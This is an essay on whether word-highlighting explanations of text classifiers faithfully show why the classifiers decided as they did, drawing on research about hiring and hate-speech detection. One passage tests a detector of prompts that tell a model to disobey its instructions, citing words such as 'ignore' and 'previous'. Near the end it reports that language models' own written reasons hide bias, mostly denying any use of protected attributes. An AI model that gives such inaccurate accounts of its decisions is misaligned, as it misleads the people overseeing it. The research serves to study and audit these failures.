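The second row has the same structure as the CV example. When "velvet" and "cobalt" were both in the note, deleting one left the probability of "immediate" at 0.97 or higher, so occlusion often missed them. Comprehensiveness removes the top-ranked words together, so it also revealed the failure here, at 0.464 for occlusion and 0.722 for KernelSHAP. This measure seems to work reasonably well when a model depends heavily on a few words.

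But despite its perfect scores, KernelSHAP doesn't show how many code words an applicant would have to remove to get a different result. It splits the credit equally between two code words whether either one is enough to trigger the rule or the rule requires both. The applicant would have to remove both words in the first case but only one in the second. To tell the cases apart, Delaunay had to compute another score for each pair of words. With probabilities, this score identified the rule in 82% of the tests with two interchangeable words and 57% of those with three. With log-odds, it did so in 100% and 89%.

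Finding "velvet" in a medical note is also much easier than working out how a classifier weighed forty ordinary phrases in a CV, so passing these tests shows only that a method can find a conspicuous word with a large effect. A method that fails them shouldn't be trusted with similar redundancy in real texts.

### Data without a signal

The opposite test is to train a classifier on data with nothing to learn. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, made randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times on each of three such datasets, and the classifiers did no better than chance, as expected. They then applied six explanation methods to 1,000 new sequences per dataset and recorded which token each method ranked first. Because a token's position carried no information about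 the label, each of the 20 positions should rank first about equally often.

The explanations did not treat all positions in the text equally. The researchers measured the departure from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, plain gradients scored between 0.39 and 0.53 on the three datasets, and LIME between 0.15 and 0.24. In one case, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the text. Some methods were also biased towards certain tokens. In one example, integrated gradients highlighted full stops more often than commas. The newer ModernBERT tended to produce less position bias than BERT but more token bias.

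These preferences may accurately reflect the model. Even a network trained on noise may respond more strongly to the first token because of its architecture or random starting weights, and a faithful explanation would then favour that token too. Kamp and colleagues recognise that their measure combines the model's preferences with the method's. They attribute part of the bias to the methods because different methods showed different patterns on the same trained models. That is reasonable, but the methods also measure different things, so some difference is expected.

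Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect any of this. Both were close to zero for every method, including plain gradients, because the model's output was a guess and removing a token hardly changed it. An employer whose classifier is little better than chance could therefore display confident-looking highlights, and the standard measures would not show which method was most biased. Kamp and colleagues suggest treating near-zero scores as a warning about the model, which seems a good use for them.

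A second experiment used real sentences and a task that the classifiers learned almost perfectly, detecting whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Three sentences of the same kind were joined in all six possible orders, so that the most informative sentence appeared equally often in each position. BERT's explanations still gave slightly more weight to the last sentence, especially for texts that described no cause. For those texts, the explanation methods also highlighted more punctuation and function words, since there was no causal word to highlight. Many job rejections are also based on something missing from the text. If an applicant's letter lacks relevant experience, the software cannot highlight the missing words and will highlight something else.

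### When methods disagree

A deployer might run several methods and trust an explanation if they agree, but the methods can disagree widely. Rawal and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction that a person had diabetes. Gradients gave the most weight to family history, while SHAP gave it to glucose. LIME and integrated gradients counted body-mass index towards diabetes, and SHAP counted it against.

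An explanation method that disagrees with the others deserves suspicion. In the no-signal experiments, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased towards particular positions in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the most biased towards particular tokens in four of the six.

Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the methods can share a fault. When any one of three code words was enough to determine the classifier's output, occlusion and LIME both did badly, and only KernelSHAP found all three words. A deployer who followed the majority could have rejected the best explanation. Agreement is even weaker evidence when the methods are versions of one technique. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, fit almost the same regression.

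### Triage notes and malicious prompts

The most recent results on a task resembling a real decision also come from Delaunay. He generated emergency-department notes from templates. Each note had one or two sentences with a clinical warning sign, such as very low blood pressure, and two neutral sentences. A third of the notes also had an alarming sentence with no clinical meaning, such as one saying that the family was extremely worried.

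| Method | Comprehensiveness | Top words in warning-sign sentences | Top words in alarming sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.433 | 55% | 16% |
| LIME | 0.464 | 50% | 13% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.453 | 48% | 14% |
| Random | 0.056 | 33% | 26% |

All three methods easily beat chance. But about half of the top-ranked words were outside the sentences that should have decided the case, and the method with the lowest comprehensiveness found the most words inside those sentences. It is hard to tell whether the methods missed the warning signs or the model partly relied on other words. These figures come from the smallest model, which put only 64% of the notes in the right category, so it may well have relied on the wrong words. The last two columns cover only notes that it classified correctly. The larger models got at least 97% right, but Delaunay tested their explanations on only 24 texts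 per model. The notes are also synthetic, and real ones are longer and messier.

In another test, a model had to detect prompts written to make a language model disobey its instructions. Only 9% of KernelSHAP's top-ranked words were typical attack words such as "ignore" and "previous", compared with 33% for occlusion. This was one of the four models on which KernelSHAP had found every planted code word. KernelSHAP could still be right if the model recognised attacks by other words, but the planted test can't show whether it did. A supplier who advertised the 100% score from that test would give customers a poor idea of what to expect.

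### What the impossibility theorems prove

These experiments leave open whether a better method could solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no general solution exists for one important family of methods and one kind of question.

Complete and linear methods include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The question is how the output would change if one feature changed somewhat, for example whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the output.

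Suppose two classifiers score applicants only by years of experience. Both give 0.30 for no experience, the baseline, and 0.50 for five years, so completeness requires an attribution of +0.20 for experience in both cases. For six years, the first classifier gives 0.54, but the second gives 0.46 because it penalises overqualification. An applicant with five years' experience who sees +0.20 therefore can't tell whether another year would raise her score.

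Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. Choose any two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near the person's actual value, and any attribution score. There are models that respond in each of the two ways and give the feature exactly that score, because a model's behaviour far from the person's value can make up the difference. For any rule that infers the response from the score alone,

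$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

where these are the rule's worst-case chances of recognising each of the two responses correctly. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can guarantee more than a coin does.

The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues requires features that vary continuously, a baseline that lies at least partly outside the range being explained, and a class of models flexible enough to fit the shapes it uses, as neural networks are. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores are useless for the particular classifier an employer bought, whose training may have ruled out the cases the proof relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limitation by showing that, for a very simple family of curves, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time on average. In experiments with real networks, SHAP and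 integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Those networks classified tabular data and images, so the result may not fully carry over to text.

Text doesn't fit the theorem exactly, because a phrase is either in the CV or not. But the same problem arises when phrases interact, as it did with the code words. If a classifier lowered the CV's score to 0.40 only when both phrases were present, each phrase would still get a Shapley value of −0.15, although changing either one would now be enough to get an interview.

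Even given the theorems, attribution scores are reliable for linear models, and gradients correctly describe the effect of a small enough change. Most usefully, anyone who can run the classifier can test its behavior directly by changing the input and reading the new output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know and then running the model as many times as needed to find out. No one can try every possible change to a text, but attribution scores could still suggest which ones to try.

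### What a deployer may claim

An employer whose explanation software does well in testing could honestly publish a claim like this: "On 500 recent CVs in English, replacing the 10% of words that KernelSHAP ranked highest lowered this version of our classifier's probability of rejection by 0.31 on average. Replacing the same number of random words lowered it by 0.04." The claim is limited to one method, one model and one kind of text because the results above varied with each. KernelSHAP and occlusion performed very differently on the same rules. KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness ranged from 0.39 to 0.59 across four models on the same 24 texts. The bias of plain gradients on ModernBERT ranged from 0.05 to 0.66 depending on which meaningless tokens the sequences contained. If the supplier updates the classifier, the employer should run the test again.

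The employer can't infer from the average that any particular highlight is faithful. If 20 of 2,000 CVs mention a women's club or college, about five of the 500 in the test will, and the software could get all five wrong with hardly any effect on the average. If a rejected applicant asks about her CV, the employer needs to test that CV individually. It can replace the marked phrases with neutral wording, run the classifier again, and tell her whether she would have had an interview with the new wording.

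## What harm does a convincing but unfaithful explanation do?

An employer that doesn't check its highlights against the classifier may send out highlights that look sensible but are wrong. Take the applicant who wrote, "I managed a warehouse team of twelve, then spent two years caring for my father." Suppose the classifier rejected her letter because of the words about her father, and would have accepted it with neutral wording there. The software highlights "team of twelve" instead. The job involves running a team of fifty, so everyone who sees the highlight concludes that she hasn't managed enough people.

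### How one false highlight misleads four parties

The applicant answers that objection by appealing with a reference that proves she once ran a night shift of forty, which she had left out of her letter. The employer adds the night shift to the letter and reruns the classifier, which rejects her again because the words about her father are still there. She has used her appeal on a point that made no difference. Or she might accept the objection, not appeal, and spend a year looking for a job with a bigger team. If the employer had told her nothing, she would at least have known that she didn't know the reason.

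The recruiter could have overruled the classifier. He regularly interviews applicants who have managed no more than twelve people, but seeing those words highlighted in red makes twelve seem too few, so he agrees with the rejection.

The employer's managers look through a month of rejections, see team sizes highlighted in many of them, and ask the supplier to make the classifier less strict about team size. The supplier retrains it and the managers record the problem as solved, but the classifier still rejects carers.

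An auditor who wants to know whether the employer disadvantages carers reads 200 highlighted rejections. Hardly any of the highlights mention family or caring, so she reports that she found no sign of a problem. She could have avoided this mistake by comparing the classifier's acceptance rates for carers and other applicants, which doesn't require highlights.

Normally these people might catch each other's mistakes. An applicant can appeal a careless recruiter's decision, and an auditor can find what the managers missed. But here they all rely on the same software, so they are likely to make the same mistake, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation.

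### Why unfaithful and plausible is the worst combination

An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, and plausible or implausible, which gives four combinations.

| Explanation | What lowered the score | What the software highlights | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, plausible | "no forklift licence", for a job that requires one | "no forklift licence" | The applicant understands the reason and can correct it if she has a licence |
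| Faithful, implausible | "caring for my father" | "caring for my father" | The recruiter asks what this has to do with the job |
| Unfaithful, implausible | "caring for my father" | "then" and a comma | Readers doubt the software |
| Unfaithful, plausible | "caring for my father" | "team of twelve" | Readers accept a false reason |

The highlights on "then" and "team of twelve" are equally false, but the first makes people suspicious, while the second seems plausible and so gives them reason to stop looking. The second highlight also hides the defect best when the defect is most embarrassing, because it replaces a reason the employer could not defend with a respectable one.

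Faithful explanations can also do harm when they seem implausible, because some good evidence looks odd. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, mention that fake hotel reviews tend to be less specific about the layout of the place, which few readers would think to check. Someone who sees such a cue highlighted may overrule a correct output, but they have at least seen the true reason and can discuss it with others. If the output is correct, a false reason may do little immediate damage. The ranking in the table is therefore most convincing for wrong decisions that somebody might still correct.

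### What happens when people see explanations

The warehouse example assumes that people accept convincing reasons without much resistance. Experiments support this in part.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. It was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 law questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. About 100 people completed each version.

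Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people averaged 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% when the software also highlighted words supporting the AI's answer. But an explanation of the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right, and made them less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people were 5% more accurate with an explanation even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books unaided, and so learned to rely on it less. If so, explanations do the most harm where reviewers can't easily see the error themselves, which is also where they most need help.

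For the reviews in their experiment, Bansal and colleagues used LIME with a neural classifier because human judges had consistently ranked that combination highest. In another version, one of the researchers picked a short, convincing phrase from the text for each possible answer, without considering how the classifier worked. These handpicked phrases did not make participants significantly more accurate than LIME's highlights did. Yet 70% of the people who saw them with beer reviews called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. For book reviews, it was 65% and 49%. An employer that chose explanation software by asking its recruiters what they found useful could easily end up with explanations that don't describe its classifier at all.

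Lai and Tan tested whether meaningless highlights also persuade people. In each version of their experiment, 80 people each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while the classifier was right 87% of the time. People's accuracy rose to 61.9% when the researchers showed them the classifier's label, and to 72.5% when they also highlighted the words with the largest weights.

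Most of that improvement came from participants following the classifier more often. They accepted its label in 78.7% of cases with the real highlights and 73.4% with highlights on random words, both significantly more often than with the label alone. So the real highlights conveyed something, but random ones had much of the same effect. Following the classifier more often helped here because it was far more accurate than the participants. With a worse classifier, the same random highlights could have made people less accurate. Participants accepted correct labels somewhat more often than incorrect ones, but with the real highlights this difference wasn't statistically significant.

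Not every experiment finds that false explanations change what people do. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants could change their guesses after seeing predictions from a pretend AI that was right only half the time. Half the participants also saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Both groups switched to the AI's answer in only 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Seven people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten without.

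Participants' reported trust showed a different pattern. Among the 31 who completed a trust questionnaire, the median score was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, on a scale from −2 to 2. None of the participants remarked that some explanations mentioned things the AI supposedly had no access to, such as how the singer performed. The study was small and the differences between the groups were not significant, so it gives little support for either conclusion. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people may have kept to their guesses because they had already committed to them. An employer could cheaply try having recruiters record an opinion of each letter before they see the score.

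Aziz (2026) tested this in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland. Eight participants looked at 100 hate-speech classifications in four versions. One version gave only the label from a BERT classifier. The other three added an explanation by a GPT language model, which wrote it independently, with BERT's label, or with both the label and SHAP's token scores. Participants rated each version for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, producing 9,600 ratings. They rated all the written explanations well above the label alone. When the classification was wrong, their trust was still 96% to 98% as high as when it was right.

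Aziz also reports that participants couldn't tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, because the correlation between their faithfulness ratings and the true values was close to zero. But the true values came from words that people had marked as reasons for calling a post hateful, not from tests of what affected BERT's output. An explanation that named a slur would count as faithful even if BERT had reacted to something else. The thesis therefore shows only that ratings didn't follow the annotators' choices. Judging whether an explanation matches what affected BERT's output is harder, and people probably can't do it, because a post and its explanation contain almost no information about what the classifier did. For the same reason, telling recruiters to read highlights more critically is unlikely to help much.

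### What a substituted explanation would do

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) comes closest to the warehouse case, although all its highlights were faithful. The researchers asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. They trained two simple classifiers, one that could use only words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and one that could use only words that predict gender, which included "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". They selected biographies on which the two classifiers agreed, so every participant saw the same eight right recommendations and six wrong ones. The wrong ones all followed a gender stereotype, calling a female professor a teacher or a male teacher a professor.

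| What participants saw | Accuracy | Fairness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 59.5% | not asked |
| Job-related words highlighted | 56.9% | 3.53 |
| Gendered words highlighted | 58.0% | 2.54 |

Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas, that people who saw gendered words highlighted overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words highlighted. In every version, people overruled incorrect recommendations more often than correct ones, but neither kind of highlight made them better at telling the two apart. Without explanations, people mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than men professors, and the extra overruling prompted by gendered highlights cut that gap to 9.7 points. The errors fell differently on women and men, but accuracy did not differ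 significantly.

Suppose a supplier sold the classifier that relied on gendered words but attached the job-related highlights from the other one. Its customers would see exactly what the participants with job-related highlights saw, because the two classifiers made identical recommendations. Judging by those participants, the customers would think the classifier fairer and overrule it less. The gaps between men and women would also be larger than with no explanation, as they were in the experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that someone could exploit explanations in this way to influence how people rely on an AI. The same thing could happen by accident if the software highlighted the wrong words.

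Some findings are more hopeful. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared an AI's advice on parole decisions with and without such explanations, and its title states its conclusion. Explanations aimed at fairness may do better than highlights of influential words. On average, though, explanations seem to change little. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* describes an analysis of more than 300 measured effects, in which explanations had no significant influence on how well people and AI performed together. Given what Bansal and colleagues found, an average near zero could still include many reviewers whom an explanation led to make a mistake.

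### A faithful highlight can still mislead

Suppose the software correctly highlights "two years caring for my father". The applicant assumes that the employer penalises gaps in employment, because a recruiter might reason that way, and she sends proof that she worked part-time throughout. But the classifier may have learned nothing about gaps and may lower the score of every letter that contains "caring", including one from someone who describes himself as caring about safety. If so, she has inferred the wrong reason from a correct highlight.

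Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that an explanation of behaviour has two parts: the chain of causes that led to the decision, and the intention that people read into it, which they call social attribution. People attribute intention very readily, and in a well-known 1944 experiment they attributed emotions and purposes to moving shapes. When an explanation highlights words in a text, a reader might assume that the classifier picked out the important words and then based its decision on them, or that it decided first and the words are evidence for the decision. An explanation can describe the causes accurately and still mislead if the system doesn't behave as the reader assumes.

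Jacovi and Goldberg's main examples are two-part systems, like the one Lei and colleagues designed, in which a selector picks some words and a predictor receives only those. Researchers usually call such highlights faithful because the predictor had no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The system wrongly labels it negative because the selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews. If the review had said "Hawaii" instead, the label would have been positive. But the developers trained the selector to pick the kind of words people give as reasons, and people avoid citing a country. So it passes on "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative".

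The label depended on a country's name, but a reader would conclude that the system had made an innocent mistake about the word "disappointed". Someone could object that this highlight isn't faithful at all, because it describes the predictor and leaves out the selector, which really determined the decision. That seems right for anyone who wants to contest the label. Yet a supplier can meet an accepted technical definition of faithfulness and still give the person a false reason, so a buyer needs to ask which part of the system the supplier's claim covers.

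A selector could also signal its decision through the positions of the highlights, whatever the words are, for instance by marking words near the start for one label and near the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether the positions carried such information, they tried to predict several systems' decisions from them alone. On film reviews they were right 69% of the time for one system, where guessing would give 50%. They accept that this doesn't prove the predictor used the positions, only that nothing in the design prevented it.

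Their remedy is to have the model decide on the full text first. The selector then looks for a passage that leads the same model to the same decision, and the software checks that it does. Passing the check shows only that the highlighted words support the decision, not that they are everything the model considered. This rules out the trick with "Iran", because the selector can no longer influence the label. It would help our applicant less. A sensible classifier rejects almost any fragment of a letter, so "team of twelve" would probably pass the check, just as the words about her father would.

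### Deception, recklessness or honest error

A model has no intentions for which anyone could blame it, although Jacovi and Goldberg write of a model's incentive to lie. The developers who trained a selector to give respectable reasons do have such intentions, and so does an employer who emails an applicant, "These words lowered your score." How seriously the employer has wronged the applicant depends on what it knew when it sent the email.

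The employer deceived her if it knew the explanation was false or misleading and wanted her to believe it. For example, the manager would be lying if an analyst had reported that replacing "team of twelve" didn't change the score, and the manager sent the highlight anyway because it would be easier to defend than the truth. An employer can also deceive someone without stating anything false, for instance by telling the chess player only that changing "Smith College" alone made no difference.

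Recklessness requires less knowledge. The employer doesn't know that this highlight is false, but it knows there is a serious risk that it is, and sends it without a test or a warning. Someone who has read in the supplier's manual that highlights may not reflect the model's reasoning knows enough to be reckless. So does a supplier that employs specialists, since researchers have been publishing evidence of such failures for years. A supplier that chooses its explanation method by customer ratings, knowing that ratings don't measure faithfulness, is at least reckless. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue for much the same reason. The person receiving the explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded to accept it.

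The error is honest only if the employer believed the explanation and had good grounds to. The employer might have tested the software on recent letters and checked this letter too, but written a replacement phrase that the classifier happened to score just as low. Nobody could reasonably have expected more of it. It still owes the applicant a correction once it finds out, and a new decision if the mistake affected her appeal. If it finds out and says nothing, it is deceiving her from then on.

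Many real cases probably fall between recklessness and honest error. Suppose a small company buys a product that promises to show why each applicant was unsuccessful, and nobody there thinks to ask whether it does. The company didn't know of the risk, but it was negligent because it should have asked before telling applicants why they were rejected. Its ignorance gives it a better excuse than the supplier has, but is no excuse if the company avoided testing because it was afraid of the result.

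Knowledge can also be divided within an organisation, as when an analyst knows that the highlights failed a test but the person who writes to applicants does not. Neither of them lies, but the employer makes the claim as an organisation, and it would be odd if it could protect itself by keeping two departments from talking. It seems fairer to treat the employer as knowing what its analyst knows, at least where passing the result on was part of the analyst's job.

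A warning can remove the false claim, though a vague one may not change what people believe. In a further experiment, Lai and Tan told participants that the classifier was only 50% accurate, and they still trusted its labels more than people who had heard nothing about accuracy. When the researchers added that this meant it was correct 5 out of 10 times, trust fell by about 10% and the effect largely disappeared. The experiment tested statements about the accuracy of labels, but warnings about highlights may well work similarly. "We have not checked whether these words affected your result" would probably change beliefs more than "explanations are indicative only". It would also give an applicant reason to ask why the employer sent her the highlight.

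### Two defences

A defender of these tools could say that every useful explanation simplifies. A physics teacher who ignores air resistance says something false about a falling stone, but the students learn how it falls. On this view, a highlight should not be held to a higher standard than the teacher's explanation.

The teacher can leave out air resistance because it makes little difference to a stone, but that would be a bad way to explain a falling feather. Similarly, an explanation of a classifier's decision can leave out whatever made little difference to that decision. "Either of these two phrases was enough to lose you the interview" leaves out the rest of the CV, but an applicant can safely rely on it. Saying that "team of twelve" lowered the score leaves out the only words that mattered, so it isn't a simplification of the truth. Whether a simplification is acceptable also depends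 on how someone will use it. A rough ranking of words may be good enough for a developer deciding what to test next, but useless to an applicant who has one appeal.

So the defence works for some explanations. People have measured air resistance, so the teacher knows it is small. But an employer that hasn't tested its highlights doesn't know whether they leave out something minor or the whole reason, and it can't defend them as simplifications until it has tested them.

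The other defence is that people also misreport their own reasons. A recruiter who disliked an applicant's mention of her father may sincerely say that she lacked experience, so a false highlight may be no worse than the answer a recruiter would have given her.

This is a good reason to distrust recruiters' explanations as well, but it doesn't make the false highlight harmless. A recruiter's stated reason, even an inaccurate one, can become a rule that he follows from then on. If he says that twelve people is too few and the next day interviews someone who has managed eight, a colleague can ask him why, and he may change his mind or at least feel some pressure to be consistent. Highlighting "team of twelve" doesn't change how the classifier treats the next letter. An employer could make the commitment itself by promising never to reject anyone for a reason that it wouldn't put in writing,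 but it would then have to check what its classifier responds to.

A more radical criticism is that any explanation constructed after the decision leaves readers feeling informed without knowing any more about how the model works, because a second procedure has produced a simple account of a complicated model. The experiments partly support this. People found handpicked phrases useful although the phrases had nothing to do with the AI, and Aziz's participants trusted wrong classifications almost as much as right ones.

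But the criticism is too broad if it covers everything done after the decision. Replacing the words about her father and rerunning the classifier also happens afterwards, yet it would tell the applicant something true that she could use. An explanation gives a reader understanding, rather than the appearance of it, if she can then predict what the classifier would do with a different letter. An employer could test this by letting its recruiters use the highlights for a week and then asking them to guess the scores of ten new letters. If they do no better than colleagues who never saw a highlight, they have learned nothing about the classifier. Doing better would show that they had learned something, but Bansal and colleagues warn that success at guessing a model's output doesn't show that people will make better decisions with its help.

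## Can token-level explanations reveal discrimination?

A recruiter who opens a rejected CV and sees "women's" highlighted in dark red has reason to suspect bias, even without statistics. Highlighting can expose bias in this way only if the classifier reacted to the word, the explanation method detected the reaction, and the recruiter recognises what the word reveals about the applicant.

The chess club in the CV example comes from a real case. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate applicants' CVs from one to five stars. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms as neutral. According to Privacy International's *After three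 years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, Amazon gave up the tool by early 2017 because it couldn't ensure that the tool wouldn't learn other ways to discriminate. The results were also almost random, according to the version of the Reuters report carried by Arab News.

Highlighting could have exposed the tool's use of the word "women's". It would probably not have exposed the tool's preference for verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. These verbs are proxies: they carry information about a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as sex or race, that the law forbids basing certain decisions on) without naming it. A recruiter who sees "captured" highlighted in green is unlikely to think about the applicant's sex.

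*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes similar faults in early classifiers for toxic comments. Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that identity words were unevenly distributed in the training data, so a classifier could learn to treat those words as signs of abuse. In 2019 Garg and colleagues found that classifiers often gave different labels to comments that were identical except for the group they mentioned. Highlights might reveal either fault. They might miss the bias against African-American English that Sap and colleagues found in classifiers the same year, because a post in that dialect may not contain any word that names a race.

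### A large test on hate speech

Wang and colleagues used two public collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, to test whether token-level explanations can reveal discrimination. They chose comments that mention a race (black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, because a slur is a reasonable ground for calling a comment toxic. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, and prompted three language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen families. They also made versions of each model meant to be less biased. They explained the outputs with 16 variants of common methods, including attention, gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and KernelSHAP.

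Their measure of how much an explanation blames identity words is called sensitive-token reliance. It is the score, among the identity words in a comment, that is furthest from zero:

$$\text{reliance}(x) = a_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \in S} |a_j|$$

Here $S$ is the set of identity words in the comment $x$, and $a_j$ is the explanation's score for word $j$. The identity words come from a list that includes 222 words for each gender.

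To measure how biased the prediction really was, they swapped the identity words for those of another group and ran the model again. They call the result individual unfairness:

$$\text{IU}(x) = \Bigl|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr) \Bigr|$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the label that the model gave the original comment, which mentions group $g$. $G$ is the set of groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the copy that mentions group $g'$ instead. Suppose a classifier gives a comment about Muslim neighbours a 0.80 probability of being toxic, but gives 0.60 when the neighbours are Christian and 0.70 when they are Jewish. The copies average 0.65, so the unfairness is 0.15. If the copies had scored 0.70 and 0.90, the differences would have cancelled and the unfairness would be 0, although the model treats all three religions differently. This can't happen for race or gender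 here, because each has only two groups and so only one copy.

### Three uses, with different results

Wang and colleagues tested whether reliance scores can help find biased predictions by checking whether comments with higher reliance also had higher unfairness. For race on Civil Comments, the correlation for BERT was 0.62 with occlusion and 0.66 with a version that ignores whether the effect was positive or negative. For Qwen3-4B, one of the prompted models, the highest correlation was 0.32, which is modest but was enough for a rough sort. The half of its 4,000 predictions with the highest gradient scores had an average unfairness of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for the other half.

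The success of occlusion is not very surprising, because it is nearly the same experiment as the unfairness measure. Occlusion masks "women", the unfairness measure replaces "women" with "men", and both use the resulting change in the score. The results for gradients are more informative because a gradient method doesn't alter the comment.

Explanations identified unfair answers much better than asking a language model did. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes had influenced each of its own 4,000 answers, and it answered yes for 86. Those 86 had an average unfairness of 0.065 percentage points, against 2.59 for the rest, so the model mostly flagged answers that the swap hardly affected. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better. The 399 Qwen3-4B answers it flagged had an average unfairness of 4.42 points, against 2.35 for the rest. Stronger models might improve on this, but reasons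 written by a model can also hide bias. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that such reasons rarely mention protected attributes and that, in all but one of its datasets, the few mentions were almost always denials that the attributes had been used.

An employer comparing several classifiers might prefer the one whose explanations give identity words the lowest scores. Wang and colleagues tested this approach with seven versions of each trained model and four of each prompted one. They used explanations to rank the versions by average reliance on identity words in a small set of comments, then checked the ranking against unfairness on other comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness on the small set, and that measurement ranked the prompted versions perfectly. They suggest that the attempts to reduce bias changed the attributions, so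 that a score of 0.1 in one version didn't mean the same as 0.1 in another. None of the measures, including unfairness, predicted which version would have the smallest gaps in error rates between groups.

**Reducing bias in training.** Developers can add a penalty to the training objective, so that the model loses points whenever an explanation gives identity words large scores:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

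$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average reliance on identity words, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of $L_{\text{debias}}$. Adding $L_{\text{debias}}$ reduced several kinds of bias with little loss of accuracy. The clearest gain was in false negatives, the toxic comments that the classifier misses. With integrated gradients as the explanation method, the gap in BERT's false-negative rates between comments about black and white people fell from 8.85 percentage points to 2.14, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%.

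But the same method widened the gap in false positives, which are harmless comments that the classifier labels toxic. This is the error that gets legitimate posts removed. Even when the researchers chose the version of the model for its small false-positive gap, the gap was 3.34 points with the penalty, compared with 1.04 without it. Anyone who calls a classifier "less biased" therefore needs to say which error became more equal, because the people who write posts and the people who read them may care about different errors.

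A developer who trains a classifier against an explanation method shouldn't also use that method to audit it. After training that reduced attention to identity words, attention-based explanations became much worse at finding the remaining bias, while occlusion was hardly affected.

### Faithfulness did not pick the best detector

The results for race on Civil Comments don't show that the most faithful explanations are the best at finding bias. Comprehensiveness is in percentage points, and higher values indicate more faithful explanations.

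| Method | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: correlation with unfairness | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX (traces each token through the layers) | 16.08 | 0.40 | not used | not used |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged | 10.68 | 0.45 | 14.21 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 11.49 | 0.02 |
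| Gradients, size only | 4.82 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 0.32 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 | 10.34 | 0.14 |
| Occlusion, size only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 22.48 | 0.26 |

On BERT, the explanation method that best detected bias had the lowest comprehensiveness in the table, and the method with the highest comprehensiveness was middling at detecting bias. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for this mismatch. Comprehensiveness depends on how a method ranks every word in the comment, but detecting bias depends only on the scores of the identity words. Comprehensiveness also measures the effect of removing words, which is a different change from replacing an identity word with another group's.

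Gradient methods produce many numbers per token, and averaging them lets positive and negative values cancel. Methods that record only the size of the effect avoid this, but they can't show whether "women" counted for or against a comment. An auditor who only wants to know whether the word made a difference doesn't need to know the direction.

KernelSHAP found every planted code word in Delaunay's tests, but it was among the weakest methods here. It took less than half as long as occlusion, so it probably used few altered copies of each comment. More copies might have improved its results.

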